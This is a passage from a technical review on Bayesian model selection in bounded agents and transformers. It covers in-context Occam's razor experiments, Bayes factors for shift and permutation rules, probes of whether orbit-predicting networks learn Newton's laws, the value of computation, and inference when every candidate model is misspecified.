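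Young and Witbrock propose that transformers in general approximate the universal mixture better than any other existing method. They discuss evidence against this, including experiments in which networks generalised well on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory and worse on more demanding ones. One alternative they offer is that a transformer resembles a mixture over machines simpler than full computers. The context-tree result fits this alternative as well as it fits their main proposal.

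### A simple class inside a larger one

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a trained transformer penalises flexible classes. It used random sequences in which the next symbol depended on either the last symbol or the last three. The second class contains the first, since the probabilities in a three-symbol rule can be the same whatever the first two of those symbols are. With an alphabet of three symbols, a rule in the first class has 6 free probabilities and a rule in the second has 54.

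The transformer trained on equal numbers of both kinds of sequence and then received sequences from new rules. On the simpler kind, its forecasts matched the counts of what had followed each earlier occurrence of the last symbol. On the other kind, they matched the counts of what had followed each earlier occurrence of the last three symbols together.

Deora and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian information criterion. On a long sequence of the simpler kind, both classes fit about equally well, so the penalty for extra parameters favors the smaller class. On a sequence that depends on three symbols, the larger class's advantage in fit grows in proportion to the length and eventually outweighs the penalty.

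A transformer trained only on three-symbol rules did not switch to one-symbol counts when it received simpler sequences. The preference for simplicity therefore came from the training data, which had to include the simple class as a separate possibility. Similarly, the transformer trained on both classes kept using three-symbol counts when the next symbol depended on the last four.

They found the same preference in regression. In each problem, the output was a noiseless weighted sum of a list of inputs, say 20. In half of the problems, only the first ten inputs affected the output. Given 15 examples from one of these problems, an agent can find weights that fit perfectly whether it uses ten inputs or all 20, but the two solutions usually give different forecasts. The transformer's forecasts were much closer to those of the ten-input solution. This agrees with Bayes' rule, because if all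 20 inputs mattered, ten of them could fit 15 examples exactly only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on short strings of bits whose labels could follow either of two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of three chosen bits. GPT-4's answers to new strings mostly followed the copying rule when the examples fitted both rules, but agreed more with the majority rule when the examples fitted only that one.

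This test had 50 prompts for each setting and used only GPT-4's most probable answer, so a slight preference would look the same as a strong one. With five bits there are five copying rules and ten majority rules. An agent that split its weight equally between the two kinds would give a particular copying rule only twice the weight of a particular majority rule, but its most probable answer would still follow the copying rule every time.

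### Shifts, permutations and changing labels

Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made a more exact comparison in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*. They built problems in which the correct probability of each model class under Bayes' rule has a simple formula, then measured how far a transformer's output was from those probabilities.

In one version, a hidden rule maps each of the 16 symbols 0 to 15 to a symbol in the same set. The rule comes from one of two classes. The first contains the 16 shifts, including the one that changes nothing. A shift adds the same number to every symbol and wraps around from 15 to 0, so a shift by 3 turns 5 into 8 and 14 into 1. The second class contains all permutations, which are the rules that never give two inputs the same output. There are about 21 trillion of these, including the shifts. A computer picks one of the two classes with equal probability,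 then picks a rule from it at random. The network sees pairs of inputs and outputs, with a new input each time, and has to predict the next output.

The first pair fits exactly one shift, whatever the output is, so both classes give it a probability of 1/16. If the second pair fits the same shift, the shift class gave it a probability of 1. Under the permutation class all 15 unused outputs were equally likely, so the probability was 1/15. For the third and fourth pairs it is 1/14 and 1/13. Multiplying these ratios gives the Bayes factors:

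| Pairs seen, all fitting one shift | Bayes factor for the shift class | Probability of the shift class | Mixture's probability that the next pair fits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 15 × 14 = 210 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 | 0.9996 | 0.9997 |

A single pair that breaks the pattern reduces the shift class's probability to zero.

Dalal and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's forecasts with that of the ideal ones. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is, and is 0 bits when one symbol is certain and 4 bits when 16 symbols are equally likely. Two forecasts can have the same entropy but favour different symbols, so the team also calculated the probability of the shift class implied by the network's forecasts.

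A small transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the ideal entropy on average. Its implied probability of the shift class was off by 0.04. When a pair contradicted a shift that had fitted all the earlier pairs, the transformer correctly changed its forecasts in one step.

Next they replaced the numbers with arbitrary labels that changed with each problem. Each problem began with a key giving the labels' order, so an ideal Bayesian agent would have done as well as with numbers. The network's average error rose to 1.28 bits, and its implied probability of the shift class was off by 0.92. It had learned that outputs don't repeat, but almost nothing about shifts.

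A larger network did not solve the problem with changing labels. Increasing the number of parameters 112-fold, to 316 million, reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. More than three times as much training did not help either. With ordinary numbers, a network of 152 million parameters had an error of just 0.005 bits.

Several checks narrowed down the cause. When the arbitrary labels stayed the same in every problem, the error was only 0.009 bits, so arbitrary labels alone were not the obstacle. Another network learned to translate labels into numbers with the key and was soon right every time. But a network that had to translate a label, add a number and translate back was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. The networks had learned each step separately but not how to combine them.

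If detecting the rule takes no arithmetic, changing labels do no harm. In a pairing rule, the symbols form couples and each turns into its partner, so if A becomes B, then B becomes A. The decisive evidence comes when an earlier output appears as an input. If this happens at the third pair, the pairing class predicts the output with certainty, while the permutation class gives it a probability of 1/14. The network needs only to find the earlier pair and reverse it, and transformers are good at that kind of lookup. The average errors were:

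| Classes compared | Error with numbers (bits) | Error with changing labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts or permutations | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| Multiplications or permutations | 0.03 | 1.17 |
| Pairings or permutations | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Pairings or cycles of three | 0.077 | 0.076 |

In the last row, neither class contains the other, so the network could not succeed just by preferring the smaller class until something ruled it out. Its implied class probabilities were off by only 0.001, although a single well-chosen pair can separate these two classes.

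Rules that multiplied by one number and added another were too hard to learn even with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times larger did no better. The cause may be the training method rather than transformers themselves. Without a special schedule, a network trained on shifts made no progress on them for 80,000 steps and then improved suddenly. In some runs on shifts, Dalal and colleagues began with mostly shifts, which made training about five times faster, but they did not try this approach on the harder rule.

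They also gave the pairing problem to five general language models from 2024 and 2025, all since superseded. The models' forecasts became more certain as evidence accumulated, as they should, but their average entropy errors were between 0.55 and 1.07 bits. GPT-4o's was 0.60, about 55 times that of the small network trained on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest entropy error, but its implied probability of the pairing class was off by 0.50, compared with 0.18 for GPT-4o, so entropy error alone can make a model look more accurate than it is.

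The factor of 55 is not a fair measure of ability, because the small network had trained on thousands of batches of these problems. The prompt told the language models only that the rule never repeats an output, not that half of the rules would be pairings, so a language model could have applied Bayes' rule perfectly to a different prior and still scored badly. Dalal and colleagues also had to estimate the language models' forecasts from the five most probable answers or from 20 samples. When they asked three of the models to reason step by step, the final answers were right only 6% to 9% of the time. GPT-4o correctly explained that outputs could not repeat, but did not notice the pairings.

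### Small average errors and large rare ones

The failure on relabelled shifts was easy to notice because shifts made up half of the problems, but a failure on a rare kind of problem can be almost impossible to notice. Li and Teng's limit on the total squared error in a world with prior weight w has two terms. The first, log2(1/w), applies even to the exact mixture. The second, η/w, comes from the network's divergence from that mixture, η, which is also the number of bits by which the network's expected log loss for a whole sequence exceeds the minimum. If w is 2^−20 and η is 0.01 bits, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

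In their worst case, the network makes about 10,500 fifty-fifty guesses after an opening that occurs in about one sequence in a million. Each guess adds at most one bit to the log loss in those sequences, so together they add at most 0.01 bits to the average over all sequences. But in a world where the opening always occurs and every later symbol follows a fixed rule, the total squared error is more than 5,000.

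That error adds only about 0.005 to the prior-weighted average over worlds, so ordinary testing is unlikely to find the problem. A tester who draws 10,000 worlds from the training distribution has about a 1% chance of drawing this one.

The designer can lower the limit for a rare world by adding more of that world to the training data. If it makes up 1% of the data and the network still comes within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, the two terms fall from 20 and 10,500 to about 7 and 1. A designer who can sort the training problems into categories can also train the network to reduce its largest excess loss in any category instead of the average. Both methods require the designer to know in advance which rare problems matter. Li and Teng's third suggestion, which doesn't require this knowledge, is to minimise the average of a higher power of the log loss, such as its square, which gives large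 losses more weight. With the square, the second term in the limit grows with the square root of 1/w instead of 1/w.

### Whether a network that predicts orbits has adopted Newton's laws

Forecasting well doesn't require a model that can answer other questions. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton's laws explain the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses and the distance between them, and also apply to falling objects and tides.

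Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then tested whether it used Newton's laws by training it a little further on a new task. An agent that already used those laws would need few examples to learn a quantity that follows from them, such as the force on a planet.

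After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, applied it to five further samples, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample, and none resembled Newton's. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they ran the same search on a predictor that had received the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

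Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that, because this kind of search returns a formula even when the answers are mostly error. A broader test supports the more modest conclusion that the transformer did not generalise by Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. It often gave similar answers for very different physical situations, and different answers for similar ones.

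Vafa and colleagues found a clue to what networks learn instead by studying the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces on the wrong squares, yet the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which is all its original training rewarded.

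None of this contradicts the derivation, which implies good forecasts on data like the training data but nothing about forces. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other, so each planet moved in an ellipse. Kepler's description and Newton's laws give the same forecasts on such data, so their log loss is the same.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own label, so the network had to learn which labels stood for neighbouring places, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the inputs during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

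The network given 100 past positions became Keplerian. Its internal activity predicted the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but predicted the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. The network given only two positions became Newtonian, and its internal activity predicted the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999, but the shape less well.

The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because a network that forecasts correctly from two positions has to calculate something very close to the force. Without any force, a planet would continue in a straight line at a constant speed, so two positions are enough to calculate where it would go next. The gap between that point and the planet's actual next position is nearly proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues also looked for quantities inside their networks instead of repeating the test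 on new tasks, so they did not show that the two-position network would have passed it.

The experiment shows that the number of past positions a network can use affects which of two equally accurate descriptions it learns. The better description depends on what the agent will need. The Keplerian network made more accurate long forecasts, because fitting a curve to 100 positions reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. But if a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, many of those 100 positions would belong to the old orbit, while the Newtonian network would need only two positions from the new one.

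## Choosing a model that is worth its cost

An agent that knows which of its models is most probable may still do better to use another. A weather model that needs 30 hours to forecast tomorrow's weather is useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella, however accurate it is. A model can also be accurate about things that make no difference to the decision, such as the colours of the cars on two roads a driver is choosing between.

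### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage met this problem in 1954, when he set out the theory of rational choice that most Bayesians still use. In his theory, the agent lists the possible states of the world, its available actions, and the consequence of each action in each state. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how much the agent values a consequence. Taken literally, a state describes everything that could matter to the agent, and nobody can list every such state. Savage therefore meant the theory for small worlds, which are restricted decision problems that leave out most of the world. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might consider only two states, rain and no rain.

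According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage used two proverbs to explain that his theory applies only in a small world, where the agent can always look before it leaps, and not in a large world, where it has to cross some bridges when it comes to them. A manufacturer can establish that no other design for a can uses less tin, to take an example from *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds*, but the designer of an aircraft's flight controls can't foresee all the conditions the aircraft will meet. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, but that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere.

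The theory doesn't specify what the agent should leave out. *Towards a theory of small worlds* attributes this to its axioms, which require the agent's beliefs to be coherent across the whole world. If the agent leaves out the wrong things, maximising expected utility can also lead to a bad choice. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* (1992) points out that Savage's axioms do not by themselves make it best to maximise expected utility within a small world. Suppose an umbrella seller earns 100 on wet days and nothing on dry ones, and the two are equally common. A friend offers a free ticket that pays 50, and the seller can choose whether it pays on a wet day or a dry one. In a small world that contains only the ticket, the two versions are equally good. But 50 is worth more on a day with no other income, so the seller should choose the dry day.

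*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) describes an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy. The analysis compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a game of chance, and the comparison may or may not be convincing. This seems a sensible way to treat small worlds, but an agent with several possible small worlds still needs a way to choose between them.

### A less accurate model that wins

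One way to choose is to subtract the cost of using a model from the benefit of acting on it:

net value of a model = expected value of acting on the model − cost of using it

The expected value must reflect what would happen in the world if the agent used the model to choose its actions. Otherwise the agent could select a model just because it predicts high rewards.

Suppose a courier can take a main road or a back road. The main road takes 20 minutes when clear and 40 when jammed, and it is jammed on half of all mornings. The back road always takes 30. A glance at the nearest junction takes a minute and gives the right forecast 80% of the time, whether or not the main road is jammed. A traffic simulation takes six minutes to run and is right 98% of the time.

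| Method | Correct forecasts | Average journey (minutes) | Time spent forecasting (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | – | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Glance at the junction | 80% | 27 | 1 | 28 |
| Traffic simulation | 98% | 25.2 | 6 | 31.2 |

The glance is the better choice, and the simulation is worse than no forecast at all. Comparing the two by likelihood would favor the simulation. If the glance is right on 80 mornings out of 100 and the simulation on 98, and their forecasts were assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.98 respectively, the simulation's likelihood is about 3 × 10¹⁷ times higher.

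The better choice depends on the stakes. If all the journeys were ten times as long, the glance would take a total of 271 minutes and the simulation 258, so the courier should run the simulation.

### Deciding how long to think

The same reasoning applies to each further step of thinking. The value of a computation is

expected value of the best action after computing − value of the best action now − cost of computing

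Suppose the courier has glanced at the junction and it looks clear. The main road will then take 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24 minutes on average. With perfect knowledge, the courier would take the back road on the 20% of such mornings when the main road is jammed, which would reduce the average to 22 minutes. Perfect knowledge would also save two minutes on average if the junction looks jammed. No calculation can save more than that on average, so the courier can reject the six-minute simulation without knowing how it works.

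The exact value is much harder to calculate than this upper limit. The agent would have to consider every result the computation might give, its probability, and the best action to take after it. This can take longer than the computation itself. Working out the value is also a computation, so the agent would first have to decide whether that was worth doing, and so on without end. A courier who spent three minutes calculating whether to run the simulation would have lost more than any forecast could save.

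At some point, a bounded agent has to follow a rule that it doesn't evaluate, such as a rough upper limit, a time budget or a habit that has worked before. Laskey's agent needs such a rule to stop drawing alternative models.

Language models may have learned habits of this kind. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families 3,000 puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome. A solver can test one pair of variables at a time, or list all the pairs and cross off those that each observation rules out. The models mostly tested single pairs when there were few variables, and shifted towards crossing off pairs as the number of variables grew. The Qwen models almost never crossed off pairs when the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, a rule under which each observation usually eliminates fewer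 pairs.

Hu and colleagues conclude that language models learn to balance accuracy against effort even if nobody explicitly rewards them for saving computation, but the evidence doesn't fully support this. The number of pairs and observations explained only a modest part of the models' choices, and the analysis doesn't compare how much computation the two methods need on the same puzzle. The models switched methods as the puzzles grew, but may not have switched at the best point.

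### What people leave out when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people choose simplified models by weighing usefulness against cost. They call such a model a construal. It contains some of the causes and effects in a task and ignores the rest. The value of a construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". π_c is the plan that would be best if nothing outside the construal existed, and U(π_c) is how well that plan does in the actual task. For example, someone rearranging a living room might think about the coffee table but forget the couch. If they back into the couch while pulling the table, U(π_c) is lower than they expected. C(c) is the number of causes and effects in the construal.

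In the experiments, participants moved a dot to a goal on an 11-by-11 grid. Black walls formed a cross in the middle, and seven blue obstacles, shaped like Tetris pieces, changed from maze to maze. Each step reduced utility by one unit, and so did each obstacle in the construal. An obstacle in a corner, far from any sensible route, isn't worth including. But an obstacle that blocks the obvious route may be worth including even if the best route stays far from it, because it is the reason to take the best route instead.

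A maze with seven obstacles has 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues found the best plan for each construal, tested it in the full maze, and used the scores to predict which obstacles people would think about. In the first experiment, 161 people solved 12 mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on a scale from 0 to 1. Awareness rose by 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predictions. The predictions also held when the obstacles vanished after the first step, which forced people to plan their whole route in advance.

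Another experiment used mazes with important obstacles far from the best route. Afterwards, 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which had been in the maze. They were more accurate and more confident about the obstacles that the formula favoured. In another version, participants had to uncover each obstacle by pointing at it with the mouse. They were more likely to uncover the obstacles that the formula favoured, and looked at those obstacles for longer.

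People might remember these obstacles only because they stood out or because the dot passed near them. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 88 people look at the same patterns without planning, and 80 others follow a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path. After controlling for these groups' answers, the link between the predictions and accurate recall fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 in log-odds. The links with awareness and confidence shrank by more than half, so the recall test is the better evidence that planning itself affects what people represent. Ho and colleagues also compared the construal predictions with ten alternatives, such as distance from the goal and two standard search methods. Leaving out the construal predictions caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit on all nine measures.

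None of this explains how people find a good construal. The researchers found one by planning 128 times and checking every plan against the complete maze, which takes far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles. They say they do not mean this to describe what people do. People probably use a method that takes less work, such as starting with the obvious route and adding the obstacles that block it.

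### Models that lead to the same decisions

An agent that cares only about its decisions can treat two models as the same if they always lead to the same ones. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise for agents that plan by estimating the value of each situation, or state. Suppose v(s) is an estimate of the future reward from state s, and π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. A model updates the estimate as follows:

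new value of s = average of [immediate reward + γ × v(next state)]

The average is over the actions that π might choose and the next states that the model predicts. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same new values for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. An agent that plans using only those policies and functions will make the same decisions with either model.

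For example, a move in a game leads to square A with probability 0.3, B with 0.3 and C with 0.4. A and B are worth 10 points each and C is worth nothing, so the move is worth 6. Now suppose the agent's memory is so limited that it can store only one number for the move, and its model has to give B and C the same probability. The true model is not available. The agent could choose the number in two ways:

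| Model | A | B | C | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Best likelihood | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
| Value equivalent | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 |

If a safe move is worth 6.2, the agent should take it. Using the model with the best likelihood would lead the agent to gamble, while the value-equivalent model leads it to the safe move, even though that model is further from the true probabilities.

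Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way even when the agent's model class contains one. They also compared the two approaches in simple tasks, such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence led to better decisions, and their advantage was greatest when capacity was lowest.

An agent may be too limited to represent even a value-equivalent model. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider an agent that can acquire and keep only R bits of information about its environment. Their method is Thompson sampling with one added step. In each episode, the agent compresses the environment it has drawn, keeping the information that matters most for the values of its actions, and follows the best plan for the compressed version. The agent's expected regret is the total reward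 it loses compared with an agent that knows the true environment. One version of their limit is

expected regret ≤ √(Γ × K × R) + 2K(H + 1) × √D(R)

K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. D(R) is the smallest expected squared error in the values of actions that a model of size R can achieve, taking the worst action in each case. Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per unit of information gained. (In the formula, R is in natural units of 1.44 bits.)

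The first term is the performance lost while learning the model, and the second is the performance lost to its simplifications. Suppose Γ and H are both 1. A small model has an R of 25 and a √D(R) of 0.01, while an exact model has an R of 400 and no error. Over 10,000 episodes, the limit is 900 for the small model and 2,000 for the exact one. Over a million episodes, it is 45,000 for the small model and 20,000 for the exact one. A simpler model therefore has the better guarantee if the agent won't use it for long.

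Arumugam and Van Roy illustrate the method with an agent that acts in N environments at once, where the reward in the nth is at most 1/n. An agent using ordinary Thompson sampling tries to learn about all of them, while their agent can concentrate on the first few. How much an agent can safely ignore depends on how quickly the details become less important. With 1,000 environments that all reach their maximum reward, the first ten provide only 39% of the total. If the maximum were 1/n², they would provide 94%.

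The limit also assumes that Γ is finite, which the paper leaves for later work to prove. The paper also describes how to apply the method to large problems as an open question. The agent has to start from beliefs about the full environment to find the best compression, so a computer with more capacity might have to find it in advance.

### A new model for each question

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, built a system that never represents the full environment. It writes a small probabilistic program for each new question, using only the background knowledge that seems relevant. They propose that people do something similar. Their system uses the language model Llama 3.1 and works in five stages:

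1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code. The code can refer to quantities, such as an athlete's strength, that the program doesn't define yet.
2. It writes down relevant background knowledge in ordinary sentences, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
3. It lists which quantities depend on which others. The system produces eight versions of the background knowledge and the list, and the language model picks the best.
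4. It writes a complete program that defines all the quantities.
5. The program simulates many possible tournaments and discards those that contradict the observations. The remaining simulations give the answers.

The system was tested on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gave the winners of some matches and was followed by eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular matches, and the results of future matches. People gave five guesses per question to show how uncertain they were. In the first experiment, 78 people read stories that explained in detail how strength and effort affect the results. In the second, 80 people read versions that left out most of this explanation. In the third, 20 people judged nine stories, each with an added detail that someone else had made up, such as an athlete pulling a shoulder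 muscle or taking an energy drink.

The system's average answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other. They usually agreed with people's answers better than those of the same language model working alone, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, and there was little difference in biathlon.

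The language model alone tended to overreact to surprising results. If an athlete usually lost but won once, it sometimes concluded that the athlete was strong. A calculation shows why a probabilistic program is less likely to do this. If a strong athlete wins 80% of matches and a weak one wins 20%, three losses favour "weak" by 64 to one. A win then reduces the odds to 16 to one, which is still strong evidence of weakness.

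Each simulated person used only one program, whereas Domke's method averages many. Wong and colleagues simulated ten people per story, but the programs were too similar to one another. The system's answers changed little between the first two experiments, while people's answers changed more, especially for canoe racing. The programs also stuck closely to the examples in the prompt. They could not represent an injury that affected later matches until the researchers added an example of how to refer to earlier events.

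The third experiment was small, and its nine added details were carefully selected from 81. The comparison also used an older language model, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better alone and inside the system. The larger gap here is that the system never calculates whether a program is worth using. The language model judges relevance, and the system accepts the first program that runs. The experiments therefore support building small models on demand but did not test whether these models were the right size.

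### Choosing the model and the algorithm together

How long a model takes to run depends on the algorithm the agent uses. If the courier finds a way to run the traffic simulation in 1.5 minutes and still be right 90% of the time, the average total falls to 26 + 1.5 = 27.5 minutes, which is less than the total for glancing at the junction. The new algorithm moves the simulation from the worst option to the best, so the courier can't rank the models before considering how to run them.

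In *Rational representations of uncertainty*, Davis criticises psychologists for neglecting computational limits when they choose a model. They usually write down a model, work out the ideal Bayesian answer, and only then look for the best approximation that a limited mind could compute. But approximation can be as intractable as exact inference, as Kwisthout and colleagues showed, and simple non-Bayesian rules sometimes do better with the same resources. Davis therefore proposes choosing the representation and the algorithm together.

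Davis uses the example of predicting where a shopper will walk next. One model assumes the shopper has a goal and usually takes the shortest path to it, so the observer has to consider every possible goal and the paths to it. Another observer might just remember how often people turn left or right at each corner and look up the answer. The right representation can even make exact inference easy, as context trees do.

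Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows exactly how the world produces a signal, in the form of a program with random inputs. The agent sees one signal and has to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Liu proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can do this for every such program unless one action is best in every state. This holds even with only two possible signals, because the program can make the two best actions almost equally good, so the choice depends on a tiny difference in probability.

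Accepting a slightly worse action doesn't solve the problem if the agent wants a guarantee for every signal. Suppose the courier's utility is the number of minutes left in an hour after the trip. Always taking the back road gives 30, which is at least 75% of the best possible utility whether the main road is clear or jammed. By Liu's theorem, unless P equals NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 75% for every signal from every program, so none can guarantee more than the courier gets by ignoring the signal and taking the back road.

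These results are worst cases, and the programs in the proofs encode hard logic puzzles. Liu also proved that if the number of possible signals is small, an agent can run the program many times, count the results and usually choose well on average. But the theorems show that even a true model can take too much computation to use, in which case the agent has to use a simpler model or accept a weaker guarantee.

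### When the purpose changes

A model built for one purpose may mislead when the purpose changes. In the game with three squares, suppose B becomes worthless and only A is still worth 10 points. The move is now worth 3. The value-equivalent model gives 2, so an agent using it would wrongly choose a safe move worth 2.5. The model with the best likelihood gives 3, so an agent using it would choose correctly.

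The objection applies only to some changes. Grimm and colleagues proved that models that are equivalent for a set of value functions are also equivalent for every weighted sum of those functions. Suppose A and B become worth 5 points each and C becomes worth 20. The value-equivalent model still gives the move's true value, 11, while the other model gives 10.25. The value-equivalent model remains reliable as long as A and B are worth the same.

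An agent can also prepare for several purposes from the start, but this takes more capacity. In the example, no model with a single number is right both when A and B are worth 10 and when only A is. The agent needs a second number, which lets it store the true probabilities. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that each additional purpose can rule out more of the equivalent models, and that only the true model remains if the purposes are varied enough.

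Building a new model for each purpose avoids this drawback, but the agent must notice that the purpose has changed. It can't tell this from the old model's predictions, which are still just as good for the old purpose. The agent also needs access to what it left out of the old model. Ho and colleagues' participants got a new goal in every maze and could look at all the obstacles again before planning. If the goal had moved after the obstacles vanished, they would probably have struggled, because they remembered obstacles that were irrelevant to the original goal less accurately.

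The choice also depends on how many purposes the model will serve. If learning a map of a town takes 60 minutes and learning a single route takes ten, learning separate routes is faster for up to five destinations, and learning the map is faster for seven or more. Someone who doesn't know how many destinations they will have can start with single routes and note the streets they pass, so they can still draw the map later.

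## When none of the candidate models is true

Nearly every model that a bounded agent has the resources to use is, strictly speaking, false, just as a street map is false because it leaves out most of a town. Many guarantees for Bayesian inference assume that one of the candidates is true. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010), social science researchers generally agree that every model in use is wrong, and a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject any of them.

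An agent can still use Bayes' rule when none of its candidate models is true. Laskey notes that someone might be willing to forecast with a mixture of models without believing that any of them is literally true. But the rule divides all of the agent's belief among the candidates, as if one of them had to be right.

### Why an agent cannot hold an exact model of its world

An agent is part of its world, so an exact model of the world would have to include the agent. If the agent has a billion bits of memory, recording the exact state of that memory would use all of them, leaving no room to model anything else. *Embedded World-Models* concludes that an agent can't store an exact model of itself.

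A compressed description can get around part of this problem. An agent might know the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and in that sense have the true model. But it could only approximate their consequences, so it couldn't calculate the model's likelihood.

Sometimes no accurate model exists, because the model changes what it describes. *Embedded World-Models* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is under construction. If the builders see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, every map will be wrong, however much the mapmaker knows. Agents that predict one another have a similar problem. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each run the other's program to predict its move, neither calculation ever finishes.

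Researchers have found a mathematical solution to the second problem. They imagine an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and that answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with such an oracle can give some prior weight to each other's true behaviour. However, these agents also need unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't help a bounded agent.

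### Becoming certain of the wrong coin

As the earlier coin with a 0.7 chance of heads showed, an agent without a true candidate usually ends up believing the closest one. Under fairly mild conditions, which Gelman and Shalizi summarise, a model's weight after n observations is roughly proportional to

prior weight × 2^(−n × excess divergence)

The excess divergence is the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth minus that of the closest candidate, measured in bits per observation.

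Suppose an agent considers only two models of a coin, with a 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of heads, and gives them equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 model by four, and each tail divides them by four. If the real chance of heads is 0.6, the divergence from the true distribution is 0.151 bits for the 0.8 model and 0.551 bits for the 0.2 model, so the 0.8 model gains an average of 0.4 bits per toss. After 50 tosses its lead averages 20 bits, which corresponds to odds of about a million to one.

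Learning is also less reliable than it would be if one of the candidates were true. Fifty tosses of the 0.6 coin have about a 6% chance of favouring the 0.2 model. If the real chance of heads were 0.8, this would happen in only about one in two million records.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses the same two candidates to show what happens if the real coin is fair. Both models are then equally far from the truth, so the agent could reasonably remain undecided. But 100 tosses might easily give 55 heads and 45 tails, and the agent would then favour the 0.8 coin by a million to one. There is a 76% chance that the agent will be more than 99% sure of one of the coins after 100 tosses, and a 98% chance after 10,000. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails also returns to zero again and again, so an agent that is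 sure of the 0.8 coin will at some point be just as sure of the 0.2 coin.

A weaker form of the earlier limit on the mixture's errors still holds. The mixture's total logarithmic score is never more than log2(1/w) bits below that of any candidate with prior weight w, which is 1 bit for these two coins. But both candidates predict badly here, so over 10,000 tosses the agent will typically score more than 3,000 bits below someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 every time. The agent could have made that same forecast by keeping its original weights of 0.5 on each coin, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

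*Embedded World-Models* also notes that the agent's probabilities may not match how often events occur, and that its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be arbitrarily bad. Gelman and Shalizi write that the effect of having no true candidate model on the quantity a scientist cares about can range from none to profound.

### How averaging can favour needlessly complex models

The limit formula describes the long run. Before that, the agent can assign belief to models that are much worse than the closest candidate, as Grünwald and van Ommen showed in a seemingly harmless problem.

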